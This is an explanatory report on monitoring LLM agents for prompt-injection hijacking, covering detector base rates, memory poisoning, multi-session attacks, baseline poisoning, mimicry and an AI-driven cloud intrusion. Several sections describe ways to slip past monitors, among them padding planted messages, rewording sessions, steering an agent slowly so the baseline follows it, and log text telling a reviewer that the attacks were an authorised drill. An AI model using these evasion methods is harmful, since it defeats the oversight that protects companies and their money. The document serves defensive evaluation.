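DriftNet caught 763 of 775 hijacked runs, but hijacked runs made up 45% of its test. If the accounts agent runs once a day for six months, an attacker may hijack it once or never. A detector would have to find that one session among nearly two hundred ordinary ones, and the published scores are little evidence of how well it would do.

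Abbasi and colleagues reviewed the evaluations of eleven detectors and similar tools, including DriftNet, TraceAegis, Praetor and LlamaFirewall. In the test sets that mixed attacks with normal runs, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. No evaluation varied that share, and six didn't test on data from a second benchmark or source. Their search wasn't systematic, so it may have missed some work.

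They then ran their own tests, published in October 2026, with several detectors that score a recorded trace after the session has ended. An alert sends the session to an analyst, so recall here counts hijackings found afterwards, not payments prevented. They built three of the detectors from simple parts:

- The **behaviour model** uses ten facts about a session, such as its length, the share of calls that send or change something, and the length of the tools' results. It ignores which tools the agent called.
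- The **combined model** adds a count of how often the agent called each tool.
- The **sequence model** uses the same ten facts and the order of the tool calls.

They also tested a text model that weighs the words in the whole trace, their own rebuild of DriftNet's design, and Meta's AlignmentCheck. They ran AlignmentCheck on two language models, the open Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's commercial Claude Sonnet 5.5. AlignmentCheck needed no training, but they trained the other detectors on AgentDrift, the artificial traces that DriftNet also used.

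### Mostly false alerts

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a detector that ranks every attack above every legitimate session gets 1. The combined model's AUROC was 0.879, so it would rank about 88% of such pairs correctly.

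Because each comparison uses one session of each kind, the AUROC is the same whether attacks are common or rare. Precision does depend on the base rate:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Abbasi and colleagues set each trained detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new AgentDrift traces, the combined model had a recall of 77.1% and a false positive rate of 19.2%. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions and attackers hijack 2% of them. At those rates, the model would flag about 154 of the 200 hijacked sessions and 1,882 of the 9,800 legitimate ones, so only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct.

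The same model looks much better or much worse at other base rates:

| **Share of sessions attacked** | **Real alerts per 10,000 sessions** | **False alerts** | **Precision** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (roughly the test set) | 3,855 | 960 | 80% |
| 10% | 771 | 1,728 | 31% |
| 2% | 154 | 1,882 | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,918 | 0.4% |

If 2% of sessions are attacks, a detector with this recall would need a false positive rate of about 1.6% for half its alerts to be real. If only 0.1% are attacks, it would need a rate below 0.08%, or about one false alert in 1,300 legitimate sessions.

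Most of the other detectors had the same problem on AgentDrift:

| **Detector** | **AUROC** | **Recall** | **False positive rate** | **Precision at 2%** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour model** | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| **Combined model** | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| **Sequence model** | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| **AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
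| **AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| **Text model** | 0.999 | 76.3% | None in 825 sessions | At least 77% |

The sequence model's AUROC is only slightly higher than the combined model's, but its precision is three times as high because it flags far fewer legitimate sessions. The apparent success of the text model and the rebuilt DriftNet, which has an AUROC of 0.998, depends on peculiarities of the AgentDrift data, as the researchers found when they tried another benchmark.

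### Legitimate sessions that look like attacks

A detector's precision also depends on how suspicious the legitimate sessions look. For this reason, *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) includes 1,500 "hard negatives", which are legitimate runs that resemble attacks. In one, an email asks the agent's user to forward a document to an audit address, and the agent's message mentions a $5,000 transfer to a vendor. The audit address belongs to the user's company, and everything the agent does serves the user's request.

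The combined model flagged 11.8% of ordinary legitimate runs and 38.7% of the hard negatives. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the legitimate sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. The 7.6% figure holds only if hard negatives make up about 27% of legitimate sessions. The accounts agent may well have a higher share, since urgent payment requests and changes of bank details are part of its normal work.

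Language models can make the same mistake. Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked the model that had written the traces to review them, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives. Its explanations show that it reacted to suspicious wording. A manual check of 1,200 traces from all categories found that 99.6% had correct labels, so labeling errors don't explain the rejections.

Training a filter on more harmless but suspicious text can reduce false alarms on similar text while barely reducing them on text from other sources. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studied filters that look for planted instructions in text. One filter had an F1 above 98% on ordinary test data but flagged 31.4% of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. After the researchers added 419 harmless prompts with security-related wording to its training data, its false alarms on similar prompts written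 for the test fell from 48% to 0.1%, but it still flagged 31.0% of the public prompts.

Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rates don't predict how a filter would perform on everyday text. Still, the difference suggests that a company should collect its own agents' unusual but legitimate sessions, because a detector trained on invented examples may only learn to accept other invented examples.

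### When the agent gets new tools

If the company connects the accounts agent to a new invoice system in July, a detector trained in March will have no training examples of that system's tools. Abbasi and colleagues measure this with tool coverage, the share of the agent's tool calls that use a tool found in the detector's training data.

To isolate the effect of unfamiliar tools, the researchers hid a random selection of tool names from the detectors and left the rest of each trace unchanged. With every tool known, the sequence model ranked sessions best, followed by the combined model and then the behaviour model. The order changed between 78% and 48% coverage, and with every name hidden it was fully reversed.

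| **Detector** | **AUROC, all tools known** | **AUROC, all tools hidden** | **False positive rate, known** | **False positive rate, hidden** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour model** | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| **Combined model** | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| **Sequence model** | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

So the detector that performs best when a company chooses it could become the worst of the three after the company replaces most of the agent's tools. It would then raise alerts on about three-quarters of the company's legitimate sessions.

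In the tests, unfamiliar tools sharply raised the sequence model's scores for legitimate sessions because of a gap in its training. The model represents each tool name as a list of numbers, which training adjusts until they are useful. All unfamiliar tools share one extra list. No training run contained an unfamiliar tool, so training never gave that list useful values, but the model still uses it to calculate scores. The combined model has a similar fault. If every tool is new, all its tool counts are zero, which never happened in training, and the calculation moves every session towards "attack" by the same amount.

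Abbasi and colleagues largely repaired the sequence model by replacing a random fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training (dropout), so that the model had to learn to work without them. Its false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many names they hid, and its AUROC with all names hidden rose from 0.674 to 0.794. The change did not reduce performance when the tools were familiar. The behaviour model still ranked sessions better when every tool was new, so it might suit an agent whose tools change constantly.

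New tasks that used familiar tools made little difference. Moving to a different kind of work caused more errors, even for the rebuilt DriftNet, which reads tool names as text and can relate unfamiliar names to familiar words. When the researchers trained it without banking traces and tested it on banking, it still ranked sessions well, with an AUROC of 0.917. But the scores had shifted, and with the old threshold it caught only 34.5% of the attacks. In web tasks, the scores shifted the other way, raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 10.6%.

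Resetting the threshold using 200 new sessions, without knowing which were attacks, helped only partly. The combined model still flagged 22% to 31% of legitimate sessions. The sequence model's recall fell to 12% to 27% when the researchers assumed a 2% attack rate.

These tests are more extreme than most real tool changes. Each of AgentDrift's five areas of work has its own tools, so removing one area makes every tool in its test new. A similar experiment on AgentDojo, the other benchmark in the study, didn't consistently reproduce the reversal between the combined and behaviour models.

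### From one benchmark to another

The AgentDojo benchmark runs language-model agents in a simulated workplace, bank, travel service and Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 629 security tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark checks what changed, such as whether an email was sent or money moved, to determine whether an attack succeeded. Its labels therefore don't depend on another model's judgment.

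Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on AgentDrift, then tested them on 2,294 hijacked and 392 legitimate runs from AgentDojo's published records. None did better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The combined model flagged 22.4% of the legitimate runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones.

The AgentDojo traces did contain usable evidence, since the same kinds of detector reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when the researchers trained them on some AgentDojo tasks and tested them on others. But the benchmarks differ in their tools, agents, attacks and definition of a hijacking, and only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference caused the failure.

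Part of the explanation is that, during training, the text model had partly learned how AgentDrift's generator wrote each kind of trace. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary legitimate training traces and 5% of the attacked ones. Pinjari and Saint-Germain also report that 29% of the planted instructions name an address at the same fictitious domain, ext-audit.com. AgentDojo also allows shortcuts, because five fixed phrases occur in 99.6% of its hijacked runs and in none of the legitimate ones. Searching for those phrases would give an AUROC of 0.998 without considering what the agent did.

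The simpler models relied heavily on the length of the tools' results, which an attacker can change. Adding 1,200 characters to each planted message cut the combined model's recall from 77% to 3% and the sequence model's to zero. The researchers didn't check whether agents would still obey the longer messages.

AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 on Claude Sonnet 5.5. It never reads the tools' results, so it can't learn a benchmark's stock phrases from them. But Meta had already tested it on AgentDojo and may have refined its instructions using that benchmark.

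Good ranking still didn't produce reliable alerts. With its standard decision rule and Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17.3% of the legitimate ones. At a 2% base rate, its precision would be 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of legitimate ones, which gives a precision of 32%, with a margin of error from 20% to 59%. That would be far more practical, but with the same model its precision on AgentDrift was only 5.4%. A company that knew only the AgentDojo result could get at least six times as many false alerts per real one as it expected.

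Filters that scan tool output for planted instructions have had more mixed results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen of them, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless text. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code. It caught 95.1% of the planted instructions in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2, the filter in Meta's LlamaFirewall, caught 69.4% of those in AgentDojo. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the same filter caught 97.5% of attacks at the same false positive rate, but they tested it on a private set of direct attempts to override a model's instructions.

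Detectors often transfer poorly, but not always. On the two agent benchmarks in Liu's study, a filter called Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the planted instructions in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Liu found no overlap between the test attacks and the training sets he checked, though those sets did contain similar tool results with instructions planted in them.

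False alarms from such filters also add up over a task. ProtectAI v2, at its normal setting, flagged 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results. Most tasks involve several results, so if any flag stopped the agent, 69% of legitimate tasks would fail. PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence.

### How rare are real hijackings?

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the real base rate. Abbasi and colleagues tried rates from 1% to 10%, and couldn't go lower because of the size of their dataset. SecurityWeek reports that Google researchers searched saved copies of public web pages for planted instructions and found pranks, attempts to influence search results, helpful guidance for agents and some malicious attacks. A count of such pages wouldn't give the base rate, because a hijacking occurs only if an agent reads the instruction and obeys it.

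Agents have also become harder to hijack. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, produced 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs in the October study. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) used records from the same model, in which attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time on the test tasks. When Shavit tried the same attack on the newer GPT-5.2, it failed in all 20 runs, although the planted text reached the agent every time.

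In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

A detector's alerts become less reliable as agents get better at resisting attacks. If a new agent model cut successful hijackings from 2% of sessions to 0.1%, the combined detection model would still raise about 1,900 false alerts per 10,000 sessions, and the share of alerts that were real would fall from one in thirteen to one in 250. The remaining attacks might also look quite different from those that fooled GPT-4o, since stock phrases that worked on a 2024 model would rarely work on the new one. The October study didn't include attackers who adapt to the detector, so its recall figures may be too high for skilled attackers.

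### What a weak alarm is good for

A detector with 7.6% precision can still save an analyst a lot of work. Among 10,000 sessions, 200 of them hijacked, the combined model flags 2,036, including 154 of the hijacked ones. Picking 2,036 sessions at random would find about 41. The sequence model is more precise, with 136 hijackings in fewer than 600 alerts. An analyst who can review only fifty sessions a week can start with the highest scores, and the AUROC is a reasonable guide to how useful that order will be.

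Reviewing alerts is worthwhile if it costs less than the losses it prevents. Suppose each alert takes $10 of an analyst's time. At a 2% base rate, the combined model's alerts cost about $130 for every hijacking found, which is good value if the typical loss is a misdirected $2,400 invoice and the company can still recover the money. At 0.1%, the cost rises to about $2,500, slightly more than the loss. These figures also assume that the analyst recognises a hijacking on sight, which is doubtful when the attacker has forged a change of bank details.

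A weak alarm can also trigger a slower automatic check. In Shavit's system, a language model writes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. Ordinary code then compares each tool call with the plan in a few millionths of a second. On the GPT-4o records, this would have cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged at least one call in 40% of legitimate tasks. A second language model reviews only the flagged calls, taking about 3.6 seconds for each. It cleared 23 of the 73 legitimate calls that had been flagged and only 1 of the 238 malicious ones.

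Clearing almost a third of false alerts is useful, but it would still leave the combined model with low precision. If the same second check worked equally well on that model's alerts, about 1,290 of the 1,882 false alerts would remain and precision would rise from 7.6% to about 11%.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports better results for a narrower job, detecting commands that a deliberately poisoned model inserts into an agent's work. A fast classifier marks suspicious commands, and a small language model reviews the most serious cases. In a test on 10,007 commands, the pair caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.7% of legitimate commands. If 2% of commands were attacks, slightly more than half of the alerts would be real. Having the language model also review less serious cases only raised the false positive rate to 4.5%. The test reused the conversations that the poisoned models were trained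 on, so the attacks may have been unusually easy to recognise.

These arrangements work only if the second check uses different evidence from the first. Two detectors that both react to the words "urgent" and "new account" will both flag the same legitimate invoice. For the accounts agent, a list of approved bank accounts would be a better second check, because it doesn't depend on how the email is worded.

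The detector in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) needs the complete session, so it can raise an alarm only after the session ends. The paper recommends it for audits and investigations, not for blocking actions.

### Testing on the company's own sessions

Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for future evaluations:

1. Report precision at stated base rates, such as 1% to 10%, alongside the AUROC.
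2. Say what kinds of legitimate session the test contains, and give the false positive rate for each.
3. Report tool coverage, and include a test in which many tools are new.
4. Fix the threshold before testing, and use dropout if the detector depends on tool names.
5. Include a simple text model to reveal shortcuts in the data, and alter anything an attacker controls, such as the length of a message.
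6. If a detector fails on a second benchmark, check whether the same design can succeed when trained there.
7. Test ready-made monitors such as AlignmentCheck in the same way, using their standard decision rule.

They also advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on local traffic before trusting its alerts. Liu recommends testing filters on the agent's own tool results. In his study, a filter's false positive rate on one agent benchmark predicted its rate on the other fairly well, but its recall on one was a poor guide to its recall on the other.

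A company can do much of this without any examples of attacks. It could run the detector on 1,000 past sessions of the accounts agent it has good reason to think were clean. If the detector flags 200 of them, its false positive rate is about 20%, and its precision at a 2% base rate would be only about 9% even if it caught every attack. If it flags none, the true false positive rate is probably below 0.3%, and precision at a 2% base rate could be high if the detector also catches most attacks. The company would need to repeat the test in July, when the new invoice system arrives.

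## How can a slow takeover be told from a legitimate change in the agent?

In March the accounts agent paid about $1,000 a day to a dozen suppliers. In September it pays $3,000 a day to thirty. The company added a new invoice system in July, and the model's developer has released a new version in the meantime. The change may be legitimate growth, or somebody may have been steering the agent a little further each week. A detector that scores one session at a time can't easily distinguish the two, because a September session looks much like the one from the day before.

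### Attacks spread over many sessions

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents a benchmark of attacks whose steps look harmless on their own. In one attack, someone asks an agent which data sources it can reach. In later sessions, they have it read a configuration file and summarise it, then send the summary to an outside address in the last session. Each request could come from an engineer doing routine work. The paper also cites a real espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers split an intrusion into small steps and convinced an AI agent over many sessions that it was doing authorised security testing.

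The benchmark has 54 artificial scenarios. Of these, 26 contain an attack, 14 contain only ordinary work, and 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. An attack scenario has about 24 sessions, and roughly four of its messages carry part of the attack. Each scenario has a written policy for the agent that defines what counts as a violation.

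Azarafrooz gave the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, three different views of the sessions:

- The **session judge** reads each session separately and flags the scenario if any session breaks the policy.
- The **full-log reader** reads every session in order in a single pass.
- The **selective reader** gets only the 50 most surprising fragments from all the sessions.

A second version of the test made the attacks harder to spot. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, reworded each session that the session judge had flagged until the judge no longer flagged it or six attempts had failed. Claude had to keep concrete details such as file names and web addresses.

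| **Reader** | **Original attacks caught** | **Reworded attacks caught** | **False alarms, ordinary work** | **False alarms, attack-like work** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Session judge** | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| **Full-log reader** | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| **Selective reader** | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The session judge was bound to do worse on the reworded attacks because the rewriter targeted it. The full-log reader's drop is more informative because the rewriter did not target that reader. The reader also had enough room, as the longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window. It caught five of the twelve attacks that the session judge could no longer detect, but it missed six in which at least one session still broke the policy on its own. Azarafrooz attributes this to a few odd sessions looking like noise among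 many plausible ones.

Seven reworded attacks were caught only by the selective reader, and one was caught only by the full-log reader. This suggests that choosing what to read matters more than reading everything. But the test used only 26 attacks and one family of models, and Azarafrooz advises treating every figure as a rough indication. There were no false alarms in 14 ordinary scenarios, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%.

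Any monitor that reads logs is also vulnerable because an attacker may have written part of the log. Some of the benchmark's scenarios end with a message telling the reviewer that the earlier sessions were an authorised drill. If the monitor drops its alert in response, the benchmark counts it as a miss. A company should accept such an explanation only through a channel that the agent and its correspondents can't write to.

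### What memory carries forward

An attacker may need only one successful session if the agent saves what it reads. Long-running agents keep notes between sessions because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Ding and colleagues describe an attack in which an untrusted source gets text written into memory, the agent later retrieves it as a trusted note, and a tool call acts on it. Filtering new input at that point doesn't help, because the harmful text is already in memory.

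*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the accounts agent's work, in which an email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent with memory might save the instruction as a preference and leak every later invoice too.

In one study, researchers planted a malicious instruction in a single tool result and followed its effects through later sessions, using 155 task sequences and five memory systems. The instruction continued to influence the agent in two ways. In persistence, the original note stays in memory and the agent retrieves it again. In propagation, the agent acts on the note and records what it did, creating new notes that contain the same instruction. Deleting the original note would leave those copies in place. All five memory systems were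 vulnerable, though to different degrees, and tailoring the planted text to the memory system raised the attacks' success by roughly 2% to 31%.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) found that such attacks on unprotected agents still worked 51% to 61% of the time with up to eight other sessions between the memory poisoning and the harmful action. A detector that examines only the final session could miss the attack because the agent would be following its own notes.

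The design of an agent's memory affects the risk. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the agent Hermes, which loads its saved memory into its standing instructions at the start of every session, was substantially more vulnerable than OpenClaw, which searches its memory only when it chooses to. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models could be made to save false memories, and that defensive instructions in the prompt gave inconsistent protection.

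A stronger defence is to record where each memory came from when the agent saves it. Under the scheme in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, a value from an untrusted source can't decide a consequential action, such as where data goes, unless it has gained a higher level of trust. The scheme blocked all 1,152 attempts in reproductions of four published attacks. Against unprotected agents, those attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time. The agents completed as many harmless tasks as before. An account number that the accounts agent read in an email in March would still be labelled with its source in September.

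Once an agent's behaviour has changed, an investigator can ask which memory is responsible. *DriftGuard* (2026) measures how much a stored memory alters both the agent's next action, including its choice of tool and arguments, and the eventual outcome.

### A baseline that learns from the attacker

Many detectors update their baseline to keep up with legitimate changes in the agent. In baseline poisoning, an attacker exploits this by changing the agent's behaviour slowly enough for the baseline to follow.

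In an invented example, an accounts agent spends $1,000 every day, and an alarm sounds if a day's spending exceeds 1.5 times the average of the previous 14 days. An attacker then raises spending by 3% a day. The average rises too, so no day's spending exceeds about 1.24 times the recent average, and the alarm never sounds. After 60 days, the agent is spending about $5,900 a day and has paid out roughly $108,000 more than it should have. Averaging over 30 days would catch this rise on day 23 but would miss a slightly slower one.

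A fixed reference period solves this problem. If the company always compares spending with March's $1,000 a day, the same limit of 1.5 times raises an alarm on day 14, when the total excess has reached about $3,600.

A running sum can also catch deviations that are too small to cross the limit on any single day. One version allows spending of up to 1.1 times the reference and adds up whatever exceeds that:

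today's total = yesterday's total + (today's spending ÷ reference) − 1.1

The total never goes below zero. If the alarm sounds when it passes 1, and the total then restarts at zero, the three methods compare as follows:

| **Method** | **Spending rises 3% a day** | **Spending jumps to $1,300 and stays there** | **Honest jump to $1,600 on 1 July** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14-day average** | No alarm | No alarm | 2 alarms in July |
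| **Fixed reference** | Alarm on day 14 | No alarm | 31 alarms in July |
| **Running sum** | Alarm on day 11 | Alarm on day 6 | 10 alarms in July |

The last column shows the drawback of the extra protection. If the company takes on new suppliers in July, the recent average adjusts after two days, while the fixed reference raises an alarm every day until somebody resets it. Real spending also varies from day to day, which would add false alarms or force the company to loosen the limits. It is sensible to use the recent average for sudden changes and a running sum for gradual ones.

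Baseline poisoning is an old problem. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) studied detectors that retrain themselves on sensor readings, such as water levels. The researchers assumed that the detectors would train only on readings that had raised no alert, and gradual poisoning still worked. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) points out that an attacker may instead want to cause false alarms. A tired administrator might well switch the detector off after 31 false alarms in July.

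*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports the same trade-off in simulated groups of five agents that learned from one another. Fixed limits repeatedly flagged ordinary learning, while limits based on recent behaviour mostly accepted it. The researchers then had one agent start giving bad answers. The limits based on recent behaviour caught the change when it took 10 steps but mostly missed it when it took 800. The slower change also did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy.

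Helm and colleagues prove that, up to some ceiling, a slow enough attacker can always get past moving limits of this kind, and they conjecture that every monitor faces the same trade-off. Their charts used only the agents' behaviour, but a company may also know why its agent changed.

Running sums have a mixed record on language models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested one on conversations with deliberately introduced drift. It caught 6 of 18 with one model and 1 of 18 with another. A simpler threshold caught 11 and 16, but also flagged 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations. These tests concerned declining performance, not attacks. In some of the data, the decline began at the first turn, before any reference period. Similarly, if somebody had already compromised the accounts agent in March, a fixed baseline would include the compromised behavior as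 normal.

### Attackers who copy normal behaviour

An attacker who knows how a detector works can also try to make the whole attack look normal. Wagner and Soto (2002) introduced the term "mimicry attack" for this in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. They modified an existing attack until it no longer triggered a detector that had learned the usual order of a program's requests to the operating system.

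They argued that testing a detector only on today's attacks is a poor measure of its long-term value. If many organisations adopt it, attackers will learn to avoid it, and it may stop working. But mimicry works only if the harmful action fits a pattern the detector accepts. A profile that lets the accounts agent pay anyone therefore leaves an attacker far more room than one that limits it to a list of approved bank accounts.

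Few tests of agent detectors include attackers who adapt. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations, and only Praetor's included them. *AgentShield* (2026) reports a larger test, of a defence that uses fake tools as traps. The researchers wrote 48 attacks meant to avoid detection, some of which assumed full knowledge of the defence, and ran them 1,728 times in total across four models. GPT-5-mini refused every attack. GPT-4o-mini obeyed 43, and the defence caught them all.

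With 43 successful attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. Traps may also work less well when an attack doesn't require the agent to use an unusual tool. For example, a planted account number leads the accounts agent to use the same payment tool it uses every day.

Comparing an agent with its own past, rather than with agents in general, may make mimicry harder. *ProvAgent* (2026) applies this idea to ordinary computer systems by learning what each program or user normally does. Detection stayed stable when attacks were padded with harmless activity, apparently because activity that was normal elsewhere was unusual for that program or user. The test used recorded computer activity and did not include language-model agents, whose normal behaviour varies more.

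### Recording honest changes

A company can make legitimate changes easier to recognise by recording them in advance. For each change to the model, instructions, tools or job, the record should include what will change, when, who approved it and what effect they expect. The person or system that approves the change should sign the record with a key that the agent can't use, because otherwise a hijacked agent could approve its own changes.

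Such a record makes the July alarm much easier to assess. Suppose that, according to the record, new suppliers should raise spending to $1,600 a day. A rise to that amount would match the record, but if spending rose to $2,900, the record would explain less than a third of the increase. If the extra money went to new bank accounts of old suppliers, the record would not explain any of the increase.

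Otsuka and colleagues describe two ways to make these records harder to falsify. One is a log of model updates in which each entry contains a cryptographic reference to the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry without detection. The other puts a fingerprint of the model and its software version into the agent's identity document, so any modification invalidates the identity. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't compute that fingerprint and has to rely on the provider's version name.

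After a major change, the baseline needs a planned reset. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a detector's old error guarantees may no longer hold after such a change and may need rebuilding. The reset is also risky, because anything an attacker does while the detector is learning could become part of the new baseline. The company can reduce this risk by building the new baseline only from sessions that a person has checked, and by keeping fixed rules such as the daily spending cap in force during the reset. It could also run the old and new versions of the agent on the same 50 past invoices, without making real payments, and compare what they do.

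A reasonable policy for the accounts agent might be:

| **Change** | **Baseline** | **Re-enrolment** |
|---|---|---|
| **New model version** | Rebuild all behavioural baselines | Yes |
| **Edited instructions** | Rebuild those the edit affects | Yes, if the job becomes broader |
| **New tool** | Rebuild tool use and order; keep spending | Yes, for the new tool's permissions |
| **More suppliers** | Reset spending to the approved level | No |
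| **New memories** | Keep | No, but check the source of any memory that affects payments |
| **No recorded change** | Keep, and investigate the difference | Not until somebody has explained it |

Memory is the hardest of these to manage, because it changes every day and nobody can approve every note.

Re-enrolment means repeating the March checks that the change has made outdated. Shajari (2026) argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent's authority shouldn't survive a relevant change just because the agent keeps the same identity. The proposal separates whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. A test report on the March model is still genuine in September, but it may be weak evidence about the model that replaced it.

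Shajari's system keeps a map of which permissions depend on which evidence, so that a change triggers only the relevant checks. It also numbers each version of the agent's authority. If somebody approves an order under version 41 and the agent's authority changes before the order goes out, the system rejects the order and can require a new approval. A prototype did this in a simulated trading system, the only domain the study covers. The system can respond only to changes that somebody reports or a monitor detects. How far to restrict the agent during the checks is a separate decision.

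### Does an agent have a behavioural identity?

A service could recognise an agent by its behaviour, much as a bank recognises a customer's habits, if every agent behaved in a stable and distinctive way. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) used actions on web pages to identify which of 14 models was controlling a browser, with an F1 score of up to 96%. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) uses specially designed tasks to distinguish between model versions and between harnesses, the software that runs a model and connects it to tools. According to the paper, the task can also strongly affect behaviour.

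Imitating these traces takes some effort. *AgentProv* (2026) tests whether a provider has secretly replaced a model by checking which tools the model chooses in set situations. Substitute models failed the test even when given instructions and examples for imitating the original. A substitute trained on the original's choices passed in the situations it was trained on but failed in new ones.

Otsuka and colleagues think agents behave too variably to have a stable behavioural identity. They also distinguish a model's identity from an agent's, which includes its instructions, tools and credentials. Thousands of companies may run agents on the same model, and those agents could all share much of the model's fingerprint.

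This makes fingerprints a poor way to detect a slow takeover. A legitimate model upgrade would change the accounts agent's fingerprint, but a hijacking might not. Fingerprints are more useful for detecting a thief who uses the agent's token with a different model, or a provider that switches models without telling anyone. Even then, a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the model is the same. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cites research in which a provider could train a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint.

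A company can instead track how much its own agent changes. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a stability score that combines 12 measures, including which tools an agent uses, in what order and with what arguments. A falling score would show that the accounts agent had changed, but not whether an administrator or an attacker had changed it.

Otsuka and colleagues define an AI agent's identity as the continuing relationship between what its operators declare it to be and what others observe it doing. Under that definition, an agent can change as long as its operators update the declarations to match. If the company's signed records account for all thirty suppliers and the $3,000 a day, the September agent is still the one the company enrolled. If they account for only twenty suppliers, someone should find out how the other ten were added.

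## What should be done when an agent looks compromised?

In November 2026, Microsoft disclosed that an attacker's AI agent had searched GitHub for leaked secrets, used one to sign in, and started taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys. The theft began five minutes after the search started. The secret belonged to an application, so the agent didn't need a second login factor. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a batch of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of Azure's interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the right version, without human help.

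Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who use ARTEX, an open-source security testing tool, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) attributes a five-minute theft to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average.

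### Too fast to wait for expiry

An access token often lasts an hour. A thief who copies such a token when it is issued has twelve times as long as that attacker needed. A thief who copies it at a random moment has half an hour on average, which is six times as long as that attacker needed.

Two-minute tokens would help against a copied access token, but they wouldn't have helped in the GitHub case, because whoever holds an application's secret can keep requesting new tokens. Those secrets can last for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

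Other recent attacks took longer, though not always much longer. Google's researchers saw attackers go from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intrusion that used two stolen application identities. The attacker used one to explore the victim's cloud for about 15.5 hours, then used the other to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes. These included over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes, and most of the targeted accounts were lost.

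An analyst who took 15 minutes to open the alert would have missed that entire run. The first response therefore has to be automatic, and because many alerts are false, it also has to be easy to undo. Fixed protections can act even sooner. In the same intrusion, resource locks and deletion protection blocked some of the operations without anyone having to recognise the attack.

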